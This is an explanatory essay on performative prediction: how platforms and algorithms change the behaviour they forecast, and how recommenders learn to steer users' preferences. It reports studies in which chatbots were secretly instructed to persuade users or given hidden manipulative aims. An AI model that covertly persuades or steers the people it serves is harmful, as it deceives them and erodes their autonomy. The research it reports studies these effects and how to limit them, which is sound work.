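| What the platform does | Average use | Standard deviation | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 4 | 16 + 9 = 25 |
| Sends everyone more notifications | 13 | 4 | 16 + 0 = 16 |
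| Adjusts notifications to each driver | 13 | 2 | 4 + 0 = 4 |

The insurer sees a typical error of two minutes (the square root of 4). It then buys scores for other drivers, whom the platform does not influence, and the typical error for them is five minutes. The platform could maintain the advertised accuracy only by continuing to influence drivers, which would raise the risk of some of the people the insurer covers.

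The insurer would struggle to discover this. Shmueli and Tafti argue that an ordinary randomised test on the platform would not reveal it, because the drivers whose behaviour the platform had changed would be spread equally across both groups. The insurer also can't use the error it saw to calculate what the error would have been without modification, because it doesn't know how much the platform changed people's behaviour. It would need the model's error from before the modification began. Comparing scores with later insurance claims would eventually reveal the poor accuracy, but the insurer might blame ordinary drift.

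Shmueli and Tafti describe it as a possibility that platforms steer people towards what was predicted, and say they are not offering new evidence. They do give reasons to think that platforms have the means and a motive. For instance, Facebook has offered advertisers predictions of customers' loyalty, and the law professor Frank Pasquale worried that the company would then have a financial interest in making those predictions true. Neither the product nor Pasquale's worry is evidence that a company has changed people's behaviour to make its forecasts look better.

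### Why predictable users might be worth more

Most platforms make their money from clicks and purchases, so they have no direct interest in accurate forecasts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in 2019 that they still gain from making people predictable. In passages that Shmueli and Tafti quote, he says that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks on social media will change users' preferences to make them more predictable, because it is easier to find items that predictable users will click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on.

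Suppose a news site shows a visitor one story a day. She wants politics on half of all days and sport on the other half, and she clicks only if the story suits her mood. She will click half the time whatever the site shows her. If a month of political stories left her wanting politics on 90% of days, the site could get a click on 90% of days. Predictability helps the site only if it leads to something she will click on, since a visitor who never clicks is also perfectly predictable.

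Maximising today's clicks does not favour starting this process, because politics and sport do equally well on the first day and the gain comes only later. Russell's claim therefore depends on whether training rewards an algorithm for the later effects of what it shows.

### When algorithms learn to steer

Designers can try to prevent steering by training an algorithm only on immediate results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether this works, using tasks simple enough to make any failure obvious.

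In one task, the algorithm predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error, but it also stops the other from varying in the next round, which makes that number trivial to predict. In the other task, the algorithm repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A adds 0.5 to the current reward but takes 1 off the next. Always choosing A earns −0.5 per round, and always choosing B earns 0. The researchers set the algorithm to count only the current reward, so it should choose A.

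Ordinary training almost always produced the intended behaviour. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of an algorithm in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the copies often learned instead to give up some immediate reward for a later gain. Each copy was still training on immediate results, but the selection step favoured copies that were benefiting from their own earlier choices. A standard method called Q-learning also failed without any such selection, choosing B 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

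A company could apply the same kind of selection by hand. If it runs several versions of a recommender for three months and keeps the one with the most clicks, it may be choosing the version that changed its users most, even if every version was trained only to get the next click. Krueger and colleagues also warn that the problem can arise whenever developers train a system on human feedback, since changing what people like is one way to get better ratings.

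The researchers then simulated a news recommender. They assumed that seeing a story makes users more interested in its topic, and that users return more often when the top story interests them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred rounds. The researchers built users' reactions into the simulation, so it doesn't measure how easily real readers change. It does indicate that changing the training method can increase steering even if the stated goal stays the same.

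Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each copy to a different set of users every round, so that if one copy made its users easier to predict, another copy would benefit. This largely solved the problem in the simple tasks but did not work well in the news simulation.

### Penalising changes in preference

Before deploying a recommender, designers could also estimate how it would change people's preferences and penalise it for unwanted changes. Carroll and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They scored each recommender by how well its choices suited the preferences users had at the time, the preferences they started with, and the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. A recommender that scores well only on users' preferences at the time may have changed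 those preferences to suit its choices.

The table gives results for recommenders trained on an estimated model of the users. The "estimated" columns show their scores under that model, and the "actual" columns show their scores with the true simulated users.

| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty, estimated | No penalty, actual | Penalty, estimated | Penalty, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
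| At the time | 6.49 | 6.40 | 5.78 | 5.48 |
| At the start | −0.80 | −1.24 | 4.94 | 5.61 |
| After random recommendations | 1.48 | −1.83 | 4.41 | 4.43 |

Without a penalty, the recommender satisfied the preferences it had helped to create but did badly by the other two standards. Adding the penalty lowered its score on current preferences by about 14% and greatly improved its other two scores. The estimates were good enough to identify the better recommender. But for the recommender without a penalty, the estimated score in the last row was positive while the actual score was negative, so a designer who relied on the estimate would have underestimated the problem.

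Someone also has to decide which changes are unwanted. People's tastes change for good reasons, and penalizing any change from their original preferences would make a recommender less likely to show them things that might persuade or educate them. Comparing users with those who see random recommendations allows for some natural change, though a random feed differs from what people would see without a recommender. Krueger and colleagues often prefer to remove the incentive to change people rather than add an incentive to keep them the same, because they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

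### Measuring the power to steer

A company can steer people only if they respond to what it does. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this. Let U be a group of people, F the set of actions open to a company, z(u) the current data on person u, and z_f(u) what those data would be if the company took action f. The company's performative power is

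P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) · Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where "dist" is whatever measure of change an investigator cares about and "sup" means the largest value that any of the actions could achieve. In words, it is the largest average change that the company could cause.

At the video site's stable prediction, 60% of visitors watch the film. The site could lower this share to 30% or raise it to 80% by changing its prediction. If z(u) is a visitor's probability of watching, the site's performative power is therefore 0.3. An investigator can get a lower bound on this power by measuring the effect of any single action, without knowing the company's aims or how its algorithm works.

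Hardt and colleagues proved that performative power limits what a company can gain by steering. If the company just fits a model to existing data, its expected loss after deployment is at most 4KP higher than the lowest it could achieve, where P is its performative power and K is the most that the loss can change when a record changes by one unit. A company with no performative power therefore gains nothing from steering. But the limit can be very loose. For the video site it is 1.2, while moving from the stable to the optimal prediction lowers the loss by only 0.04.

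Competition reduces this power in their models. Suppose several sites offer the same film, and the share of people who watch it depends on the average of the sites' predictions. If each site minimises its own loss given what the others do, two sites will each predict 0.7, and ten will each predict about 0.61. As the number of sites grows, the predictions approach the stable value of 0.6. If the sites colluded, they would all predict 1, as a single site would.

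The power to steer people can disappear if they are free to switch. A lender with no rivals can make applicants spend up to the value of a loan on improving their scores. If two lenders offer identical loans, applicants will choose the one that demands less, and in the model neither lender has any power left. Personalisation increases a lender's power. An ordinary cut-off mainly affects the people just below it, but a lender that could set a separate requirement for each applicant could make every one of them spend as much as the loan is worth to her.

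### How many clicks a search engine can move

In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring Google's own price comparison service in search results. Google had moved rival services down the page and displayed its own in a prominent Shopping box. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension that rearranged search results before people saw them, to measure how much such changes matter.

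The researchers recruited 85 people, who used the extension in their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024. For each Google search, the extension randomly chose whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the first three ordinary results, hide the Shopping box or adverts, or combine some of these changes. It never added anything to a page, and it usually took about 40 milliseconds. After discarding each participant's first four days and some unclear cases, the researchers had 45,625 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

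The first ordinary result normally received 43% of clicks. When it swapped places with the second, its share fell by 44%, to 24%. When it swapped with the third, its share fell by 63%. In every arrangement, whichever result came first received the most clicks. The researchers therefore describe all of these rankings as close to performatively stable, meaning that if a search engine ranked results by clicks, the clicks would support whichever order it had used. The result that Google had put first still received more clicks in that position than the others did, so quality also mattered.

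The largest losses came from combining a lower position with boxes and adverts. The next table covers only searches where Google would normally show a Shopping box. It compares each change with a page that has no box. Where the change includes adverts, the comparison page has no adverts either.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the first ordinary result |
|---|---|
| Shopping box appears | 23% |
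| Shopping box and adverts appear | 44% |
| Box appears and the result drops one place | 53% |
| Box and adverts appear and the result drops one place | 66% |

The 66% figure is less certain than the effect of a simple swap, because searches with a Shopping box made up only 3.2% of the data. The participants were also people the researchers had contacted personally. However, the European Commission's investigation had found a similar loss in Britain when a result dropped two places.

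Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use the 66% in a thought experiment about a rival comparison site. They suppose that 80% of the referrals to the site come from Google, and that in 70% of these cases the site is one of the top two results. Since the effect may be a fifth smaller for the second result, they use 0.8 × 0.66 as a cautious average. Google could then redirect

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

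of the site's traffic. The first number is realistic, because the Commission found that up to 82% of traffic to comparison sites came through Google, but the 70% is an assumption. The 66% also includes the effect of adverts, which were not part of the conduct the Commission objected to. With the 53% for the box and the lower position alone, the answer is about 24%. On the other hand, Google often moved rivals down by more than one place, which would increase the loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the result is large only if the search engine has a strong effect on clicks and also supplies much of the site's traffic.

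### Open and covert persuasion

A search engine can change which link people click without changing their minds. Many people take one of the first links that look adequate. A link's position had a larger effect in searches with more possible results, perhaps because those results were more alike. Changing what people believe is harder, but recent experiments have found that AI can be very good at it.

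In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. AI was also nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at raising real money for Save the Children. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants.

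Experiments like these guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot can try to persuade people only if a conversation provides an opportunity. They built a chatbot service and recruited voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks.

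The first group used an ordinary chatbot. The second used one secretly instructed to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a broader three-question scale, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the covert argument and 0.36 for the open conversation.

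The chatbot had few opportunities for covert persuasion. After five weeks, basic income had come up in conversations with only a third of the second group. The researchers then gave all participants a daily economics story and suggested economic topics for them to discuss, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Other political topics might offer even fewer openings. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, were about elections or voting in late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections.

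Scarcity explains only part of the difference. The covert instructions increased the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those people, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The researchers also used earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The third of participants with the most predicted openings heard 2.4 times as many persuasive arguments as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Passing remarks may be too weak to change opinions. The chatbot's sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one.

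The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in lasting influence, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. In a separate test, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. If the 21-point effect faded at the same rate, about 12 points would remain after three weeks.

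Some users noticed the covert persuasion. Members of the second group were more likely than people with the ordinary chatbot to think their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. The differences were only 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, and they did not send significantly fewer messages. But a company that pushed harder would probably be easier to catch and would provoke more of the resistance that conspicuous targeting can cause.

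The experiment does not rule out stronger covert influence. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be restrained, and did not train the model to be more persuasive or have it draw on biased sources. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. On the other hand, the researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject on which few people have firm views. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues, but note that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

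Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also finds a gap between persuasion in studies and in the world. He argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had access to superhuman persuasion, we should be able to see it working, and he finds no evidence that it is. Successful covert influence might leave little evidence, but the field experiment suggests a simpler explanation: people seldom have the kind of conversation in which AI persuades best.

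### What personalisation adds

In the theory of performative power, a company has the most power when it can treat each person differently. Experiments on persuasion give less reason to think personalisation is decisive. Hackenburg and colleagues traced AI's advantage in persuasion to the amount of information it could produce quickly. When they limited the AI to human speeds and message lengths, experts who had practised against it could match it.

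Velez and colleagues say that research on political microtargeting, which matches messages to people's characteristics, also points to modest effects. In an earlier experiment they describe, by Tappin and others, the benefit of microtargeting depended on the issue. Both randomly chosen and optimised messages changed opinions about basic income, but only microtargeted messages clearly shifted opinions about an immigration policy. The theory and the experiments don't necessarily conflict, because the theory concerns decisions that people will change their behaviour to influence, such as whether they get a loan, and a well-chosen argument gives them no such reason to change.

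Personalised persuasion may also be better at weakening people's views than at strengthening them. In experiments in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, people had personalised conversations with an AI instructed to either strengthen or weaken their views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could increase it. This is some evidence against the idea that a platform could easily make people more extreme, and so more predictable, by talking to them. But a few conversations are a weak test of Russell's claim, which is about feeds that choose what people see over months or years.

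## Learning how people will react before and after deployment

An institution needs to know how people would behave under a model it has not deployed yet, whether it wants to steer them or only to avoid unpleasant surprises. The records it collects under its current model don't normally contain this information. It can get some by varying its predictions, continuing to experiment after launch, trying out different models or simulating people's reactions. All of these methods take time, cost money or lead to worse decisions for some people, and most also depend on assumptions that could be wrong.

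### Treating the prediction as a cause

When a bank charges riskier applicants more interest, its prediction of default becomes one of the causes of default. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, suggest recording every prediction and treating it as an input to the outcome:

Y = g(X, Ŷ, noise).

Here X is what the bank knows about an applicant, Ŷ is her predicted risk and Y is the outcome. The bank wants to learn E[Y | X, do(Ŷ = ŷ)], the average outcome for people with characteristics X if it sets their predicted risk to ŷ. It could then assess any new model without deploying it, by plugging in that model's predictions.

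The difficulty is that the bank calculates Ŷ from X. Suppose it summarizes an applicant's finances as a number x, and the true default rate, in per cent, is y = x + 0.5ŷ. If the bank predicts ŷ = 2x, the default rate is also 2x, so every prediction is exactly right. But the records fit other explanations equally well.

| Explanation | Default rate at x = 10, prediction 20% | Default rate if the bank predicts 10% instead |
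|---|---|---|
| Predictions have no effect: y = 2x | 20% | 20% |
| Predictions have some effect: y = x + 0.5ŷ | 20% | 15% |
| Predictions explain everything: y = ŷ | 20% | 10% |

More records would not help, because every applicant with x = 10 received the same prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved more generally that if a model always gives the same prediction to people with the same characteristics, an analyst cannot determine the prediction's effect from the model's records without further assumptions. They also simulated reactions to predictions using census data on income. When the effect could not be determined, including the prediction as an input made forecasts for a new model worse than leaving it out.

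The bank could solve the problem by adding a small random amount to each prediction. Applicants with the same finances would then pay different rates, and any difference in their defaults would come from the predictions. If about 20% of borrowers default and the random amounts have a standard deviation of two percentage points, 10,000 loans would let the bank estimate the 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.2. If it halved the random amounts, it would need four times as many loans for the same precision. Small random amounts also give direct evidence only about models whose predictions are close to the current ones.

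Mendler-Dünner and colleagues acknowledge that lenders may not be free to charge people random interest rates to see who defaults. Other businesses may not want to make their predictions less useful to customers by randomising them. Some institutions already add random noise to published predictions to protect people's privacy, and they could use that noise to learn about the effect of predictions without making the predictions any less useful.

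A bank that can't randomise might still learn how its predictions affect defaults by sorting applicants into a few categories and comparing people on either side of a cut-off, as the evaluation of Wisconsin's dropout warnings did. Suppose it treats everyone below x = 10 as having a 10% risk and everyone else as having a 30% risk. Just below the cut-off, 15% of borrowers default, and just above it 25% do. The 20-point jump in the prediction must then have caused the 10-point jump in defaults. To apply the result to people far from the cut-off, the bank has to assume that a given change in the prediction affects everyone equally.

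A nonlinear model can also help the bank separate the effect of its predictions from the direct effect of finances. Suppose the bank predicts ŷ = x + 0.05x². If the direct effect of finances on default is linear, any curve in the default rate must come from the predictions. But if the bank assumes this and the direct effect actually includes a slight curve, say 0.025x², it will estimate the effect of predictions as 1 when the true effect is 0.5.

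All these methods assume that a prediction changes only the outcome of the person it concerns, so they don't cover applicants who game the score or effects on other people. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise using the results for small, gradual changes to a model, because the assumptions matter more as the new predictions get further from the old ones.

### Acting before the long-term results arrive

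A randomised experiment can measure an intervention's effect only once the outcome has happened, which may take years. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem at *The Boston Globe*, which wanted to choose which digital subscribers to offer discounts to. A discount costs money immediately, but its benefit depends on how long subscribers stay.

The researchers used older records to learn how subscribers' reading and payments over six months related to their revenue over a longer period. They then applied this relation to the subscribers in their experiments. If S stands for the six-month signals and X for what the newspaper knew beforehand, the estimated long-term revenue is

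Ỹ = E[Y | S, X],

calculated from the older records. For this to work, the discount must affect long-term revenue only in ways that show up in the signals, and the signals must mean the same for people in the experiment as they did for earlier subscribers. A discount could break the second condition. If only very loyal subscribers used to read a certain section, and a discount led less loyal ones to read it too, reading it would no longer be such a good sign of loyalty. Errors in the estimates matter for targeting, though, only if they change whether the discount appears to raise or lower a group's revenue.

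The first experiment, in August 2018, covered about 45,000 subscribers. For 806 of them, the newspaper cut the weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for eight weeks. It chose them at random, but gave subscribers with a higher predicted risk of leaving a higher chance of selection. The researchers' targeting rule would have given the discount to 21% of subscribers. They estimated that, compared with offering no discounts, this would raise revenue over three years by $40 per subscriber (95% confidence interval $10 to $75), averaged over all subscribers. The rule favoured subscribers with the highest risk scores, but it favoured some with very low scores even more.

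In July 2019, the researchers used this rule in a second experiment with about 95,000 subscribers, but kept some randomness in who received an offer. They refitted the rule on many random resamples of the data and set each subscriber's chance of an offer to the share of refitted rules that recommended one. If 70 out of 100 rules recommended an offer, the subscriber had a 70% chance of getting one. Those selected received one of six offers at random: a thank-you email, a gift card or one of four discounts.

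Continuing to randomise was useful because the researchers found some evidence that the relation between subscribers' characteristics and revenue had changed since the first experiment. They based the next rule on the second experiment alone. Under that rule, 23% of subscribers received nothing, 25% received only the thank-you email and just over half received one of the two smallest discounts. Hardly anyone received the larger discounts or the gift card. The estimated gain over three years was $30 per subscriber (95% confidence interval $12 to $50).

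The researchers projected that the two rules together would be worth $4–5 million over three years. They could check the method against real revenue only for the first 18 months of the first experiment. Over that period, a rule based on six months of signals earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than a rule based on the real 18-month revenue, with a confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. Rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat offering nobody a discount. Using only one month of signals didn't work either, perhaps because subscribers had not yet returned to the full price.

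The check supports using early signals for an occasional discount. It is weaker evidence for using them in a permanent programme, because subscribers might learn to expect a discount every summer, and the older records cannot show how they would then behave. Google measured this kind of learning directly by comparing long-exposed and newly exposed users.

### Searching by trial and error

An institution could also deploy different models and compare how well each does on the data its own deployment produces. The invented video site, for example, could raise its prediction from 0.6 to 0.7 and find that its expected loss fell from 0.24 to 0.23. If it kept raising the prediction until the loss stopped falling, it would reach the optimum of 1. But with only 1,000 visitors at each setting, chance could easily hide a difference as small as 0.01.

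This method works well if the loss after deployment has a simple bowl shape, so that small improvements lead to the best model. Perdomo and colleagues noted that the loss after deployment may not have this shape, even when the loss function itself does and people react in a simple way. The institution then has to search more widely, or it may settle for a model that is better than similar models but not the best overall.

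A wider search need not try everything, because each deployment also gives some information about the alternatives. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that uses the data from one model φ to calculate how another model θ would do on the same data, and then allows for the most that the data could change. With ε as the limit on the population's sensitivity and K as the most the loss can change when a record changes by one unit,

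L(θ, θ) ≥ L(θ, φ) − Kε‖θ − φ‖.

For the video site, K = 1 and ε = 0.5. The site can calculate from data collected at a prediction of 0.6 that every prediction below 0.1 would have a loss above 0.24, so it does not need to try them. A prediction of 1 could have a loss as low as 0.20, so it is worth trying. The site needs a reliable value of ε for this, because if it underestimates how strongly people react, it may rule out the best model.

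Searching this way takes a very large amount of data when a model has many parameters. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, point out that the guaranteed error of one such method shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of observations from successive deployments and d is the number of parameters. Halving that error takes 64 times as many observations with five parameters and about 2,000 times as many with ten. Every deployment also exposes people to a model that may be bad for them.

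### Assuming how people respond

The alternative is to assume a general form for people's response and estimate its parameters from data, as the researchers in Kenya did when they estimated how hard each behaviour was to change. In Lin and Zrnic's general procedure, the institution deploys a range of randomly chosen models, fits the assumed form to the results, and then calculates the best model as if the fitted response were correct.

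The response will never be exactly correct, so they ask how much this matters. They show that the extra loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

2 × (error from the wrong assumption + error from limited data).

More data can't reduce the first error, but the second usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes only four times as many observations.

Their example is a coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the prediction θ. Suppose the true chance is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.3θ², but the forecaster assumes a straight line, 0.5 + βθ. If she tries predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, her estimate of β will approach 0.325 as she collects more data. The table compares the prediction she would choose with the result of ordinary retraining.

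| Method | Prediction | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining until stable | 0.736 | 0.194 |
| Assuming a straight line | 0.964 | 0.117 |
| Best possible | 1 | 0.100 |

The straight line is clearly wrong, but using it gets the forecaster most of the way to the optimum. Lin and Zrnic found the same pattern in simulations. The extra loss quickly approached zero when the assumed response was correct. When it was wrong, the loss quickly settled somewhat above the best possible level, while trial and error improved only slowly.

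This is a good argument for using an approximate model when data are scarce, but the guarantee can be too loose to be useful. If 95% of people respond as assumed and no single loss exceeds 1, the guarantee allows an extra loss of up to 0.2, twice the 0.1 difference between the video site's best and worst predictions. Lin and Zrnic also warn that a simple model of people's responses may fit the majority well and a minority badly. The procedure still requires the institution to deploy a range of models at random, which a bank would struggle to justify to its applicants.

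### Language models as simulated people

A company might hope to ask a language model how people would react instead of experimenting on them. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested part of this idea with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each person chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with the chatbot GPT-4o. In some conversations, the researchers had given the chatbot a hidden aim, either harmful, such as encouraging unnecessary spending, or helpful, such as pointing out cheaper options. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

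The researchers then gave four language models the conversation, the statement and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, well above chance.

| Model, without personal details | Correlation | Average predicted change | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
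| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 6.1 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 5.5 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 3.2 | 21.3 |

People's beliefs actually changed by 3.3 points on average. GPT-4o underestimated this change, Gemini and Llama overestimated it, and DeepSeek came very close. These results are more mixed than Shen and colleagues' conclusion that models systematically underestimate how much people's beliefs change.

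People's reactions varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Predicting the average change for everyone would therefore give a typical error of about 22 points, and even GPT-4o's error was only about a tenth smaller. Giving the models each person's demographic details and personality scores made little difference, though it modestly improved DeepSeek's correlation. Software designed to detect manipulative language was no substitute, since the best existing method had a correlation of only 0.14 with the size of the change.

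All four models are old, and newer ones may do better. But the test was easier than the task a company would face before launch. The models read what each person had said in the conversation, which often shows how that person is reacting. A company planning a new chatbot would have to simulate the person's side too. Simulated people may help in choosing which messages to test first, but these results don't justify using them in place of a trial.

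### Whether adaptation is only a harder prediction problem

The methods so far treat people's reactions as one more thing to predict. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach has limits that better prediction cannot remove. They discuss AI systems whose developers treat the world as a fixed source of feedback. When such a system exploits a pattern in past behaviour, it gives others a reason to change that behaviour. Trivedi and colleagues expect the behaviour to change faster when the system exploits it more strongly. In one of their imagined examples, competing AI systems make false restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end the evening with empty tables, even though each system has done what its designers asked.

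They give three reasons why modelling how others will adapt would fall short. Large deployments create situations that have never existed, so no past data describe them. People who know a system is predicting their behaviour may respond to the prediction. The number of possible combinations of behaviour also grows too fast for anyone to model them all.

The claim about responding to predictions is the easiest to answer. The theorem of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon allows for people's responses if they are continuous, and Perdomo's randomised forecasts cover abrupt responses. In the Kenyan experiment, the researchers predicted almost exactly how large the ordinary formula's error for income would be once people could see the formula, though chance may have helped.

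But a fixed-point theorem doesn't show which forecast will come true if several could. If depositors withdraw their money whenever they expect others to, forecasts of a calm week and of a bank run may both be self-fulfilling. This problem is central to Trivedi and colleagues' argument. They use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society ends up with a good outcome instead of a bad one when both could last, and they think a single system cannot take over that process by predicting everyone else.

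Experiments partly solve the problem of novelty because they create data about policies that nobody has tried. The French job-placement trial measured what happened when whole areas adopted the programme. This kind of trial is possible in a country with many separate job markets, but a worldwide platform may have no comparable places that can be kept separate. Its designers would then have to predict the effects of a full launch from small trials, using a model of how people and competitors affect one another.

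Prediction may be no easier when the parties that adapt are themselves AI systems. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies what an observer can infer from the behaviour of an AI that always chooses what it expects to work best. In one example, a medical AI chooses treatments well for ordinary patients, and the observer tries to predict what it would choose for patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed. Two versions of the AI could behave identically in every case observed so far and still make opposite choices for these patients. The observer can sometimes rule out certain choices, particularly if the new situation was common in the past data.

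Trivedi and colleagues also raise an objection that applies even to perfect prediction. In an open society, people expect to be able to challenge important decisions and help settle disagreements about values. A system that calculates everyone's response and imposes the best result would prevent this. It might also change what people want and then be judged successful for satisfying those new wants. The objection is about what institutions may legitimately do, so better forecasts cannot answer it, but it doesn't show that forecasts will fail.

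The two sides differ less in practice than in argument. Trivedi and colleagues expect ordinary methods to keep working in narrow domains, and they want developers to test AI systems against others that adapt strategically. Designing such a test requires assumptions about how those other systems respond, and structural models require the same kind of assumptions. These are easiest to defend when individuals respond to one institution and researchers can measure how, and much harder to defend when many powerful systems adapt to one another and a full launch has no precedent.

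### The trade-off between changing people and learning about them

An institution's influence on people may make its data less useful, even if it observes every reaction. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that changes the people in its own training sample. For instance, an employment agency might try a model in one region, give job training to job seekers with a high predicted risk of staying unemployed, retrain the model on the results and then use it nationwide. The researchers ask how much worse the model could do on the wider population than on its training data.

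If m of the n people in the sample change in response to predictions, the upper bound on this gap includes a term that grows with m/n. A larger sample shrinks the rest of the bound, but this term remains if the same share of people change. Repeated retraining on the changed sample can increase the term. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as the model predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so good results on the training data hide the model's failure elsewhere.

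Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the result with German administrative records. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one changed characteristic in the records 14 days later. With 95% confidence, a retrained model's average loss on the wider population would exceed its loss on the training data by no more than about 0.3. The 3% who had changed accounted for 0.29 of this limit, and ordinary sampling error for 0.01. Predicting a 50% chance of staying unemployed for every job seeker would give a loss of 0.69, so a gap of 0.3 would be serious.

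They also simulated an agency that trained between 1% and 50% of another group of 41,585 job seekers, starting with those at highest predicted risk. The limit on the gap rose as the agency trained more people. They assumed that everyone it trained found a job, which no real programme achieves.

These figures are worst-case limits, not measurements of what happened. The records contain no predictions from a deployed model, so the 1,816 changes may have had other causes. The theory also assumes almost nothing about how people react, so a change in 3% of the sample can greatly affect the guarantee. An agency that knew more about the effect of its training could rule out many of the worst cases.

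The trade-off is compatible with the advice to vary predictions and keep experimenting. It concerns how much an institution can learn about a population from a sample that has reacted in unknown ways, but the institution also needs those reactions as evidence of its own influence. Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the initial model, fitted before anyone had reacted, and using the changed samples to estimate how many people will react when the agency deploys it more widely. The agency would also need a holdout group to learn how much the training itself helps.
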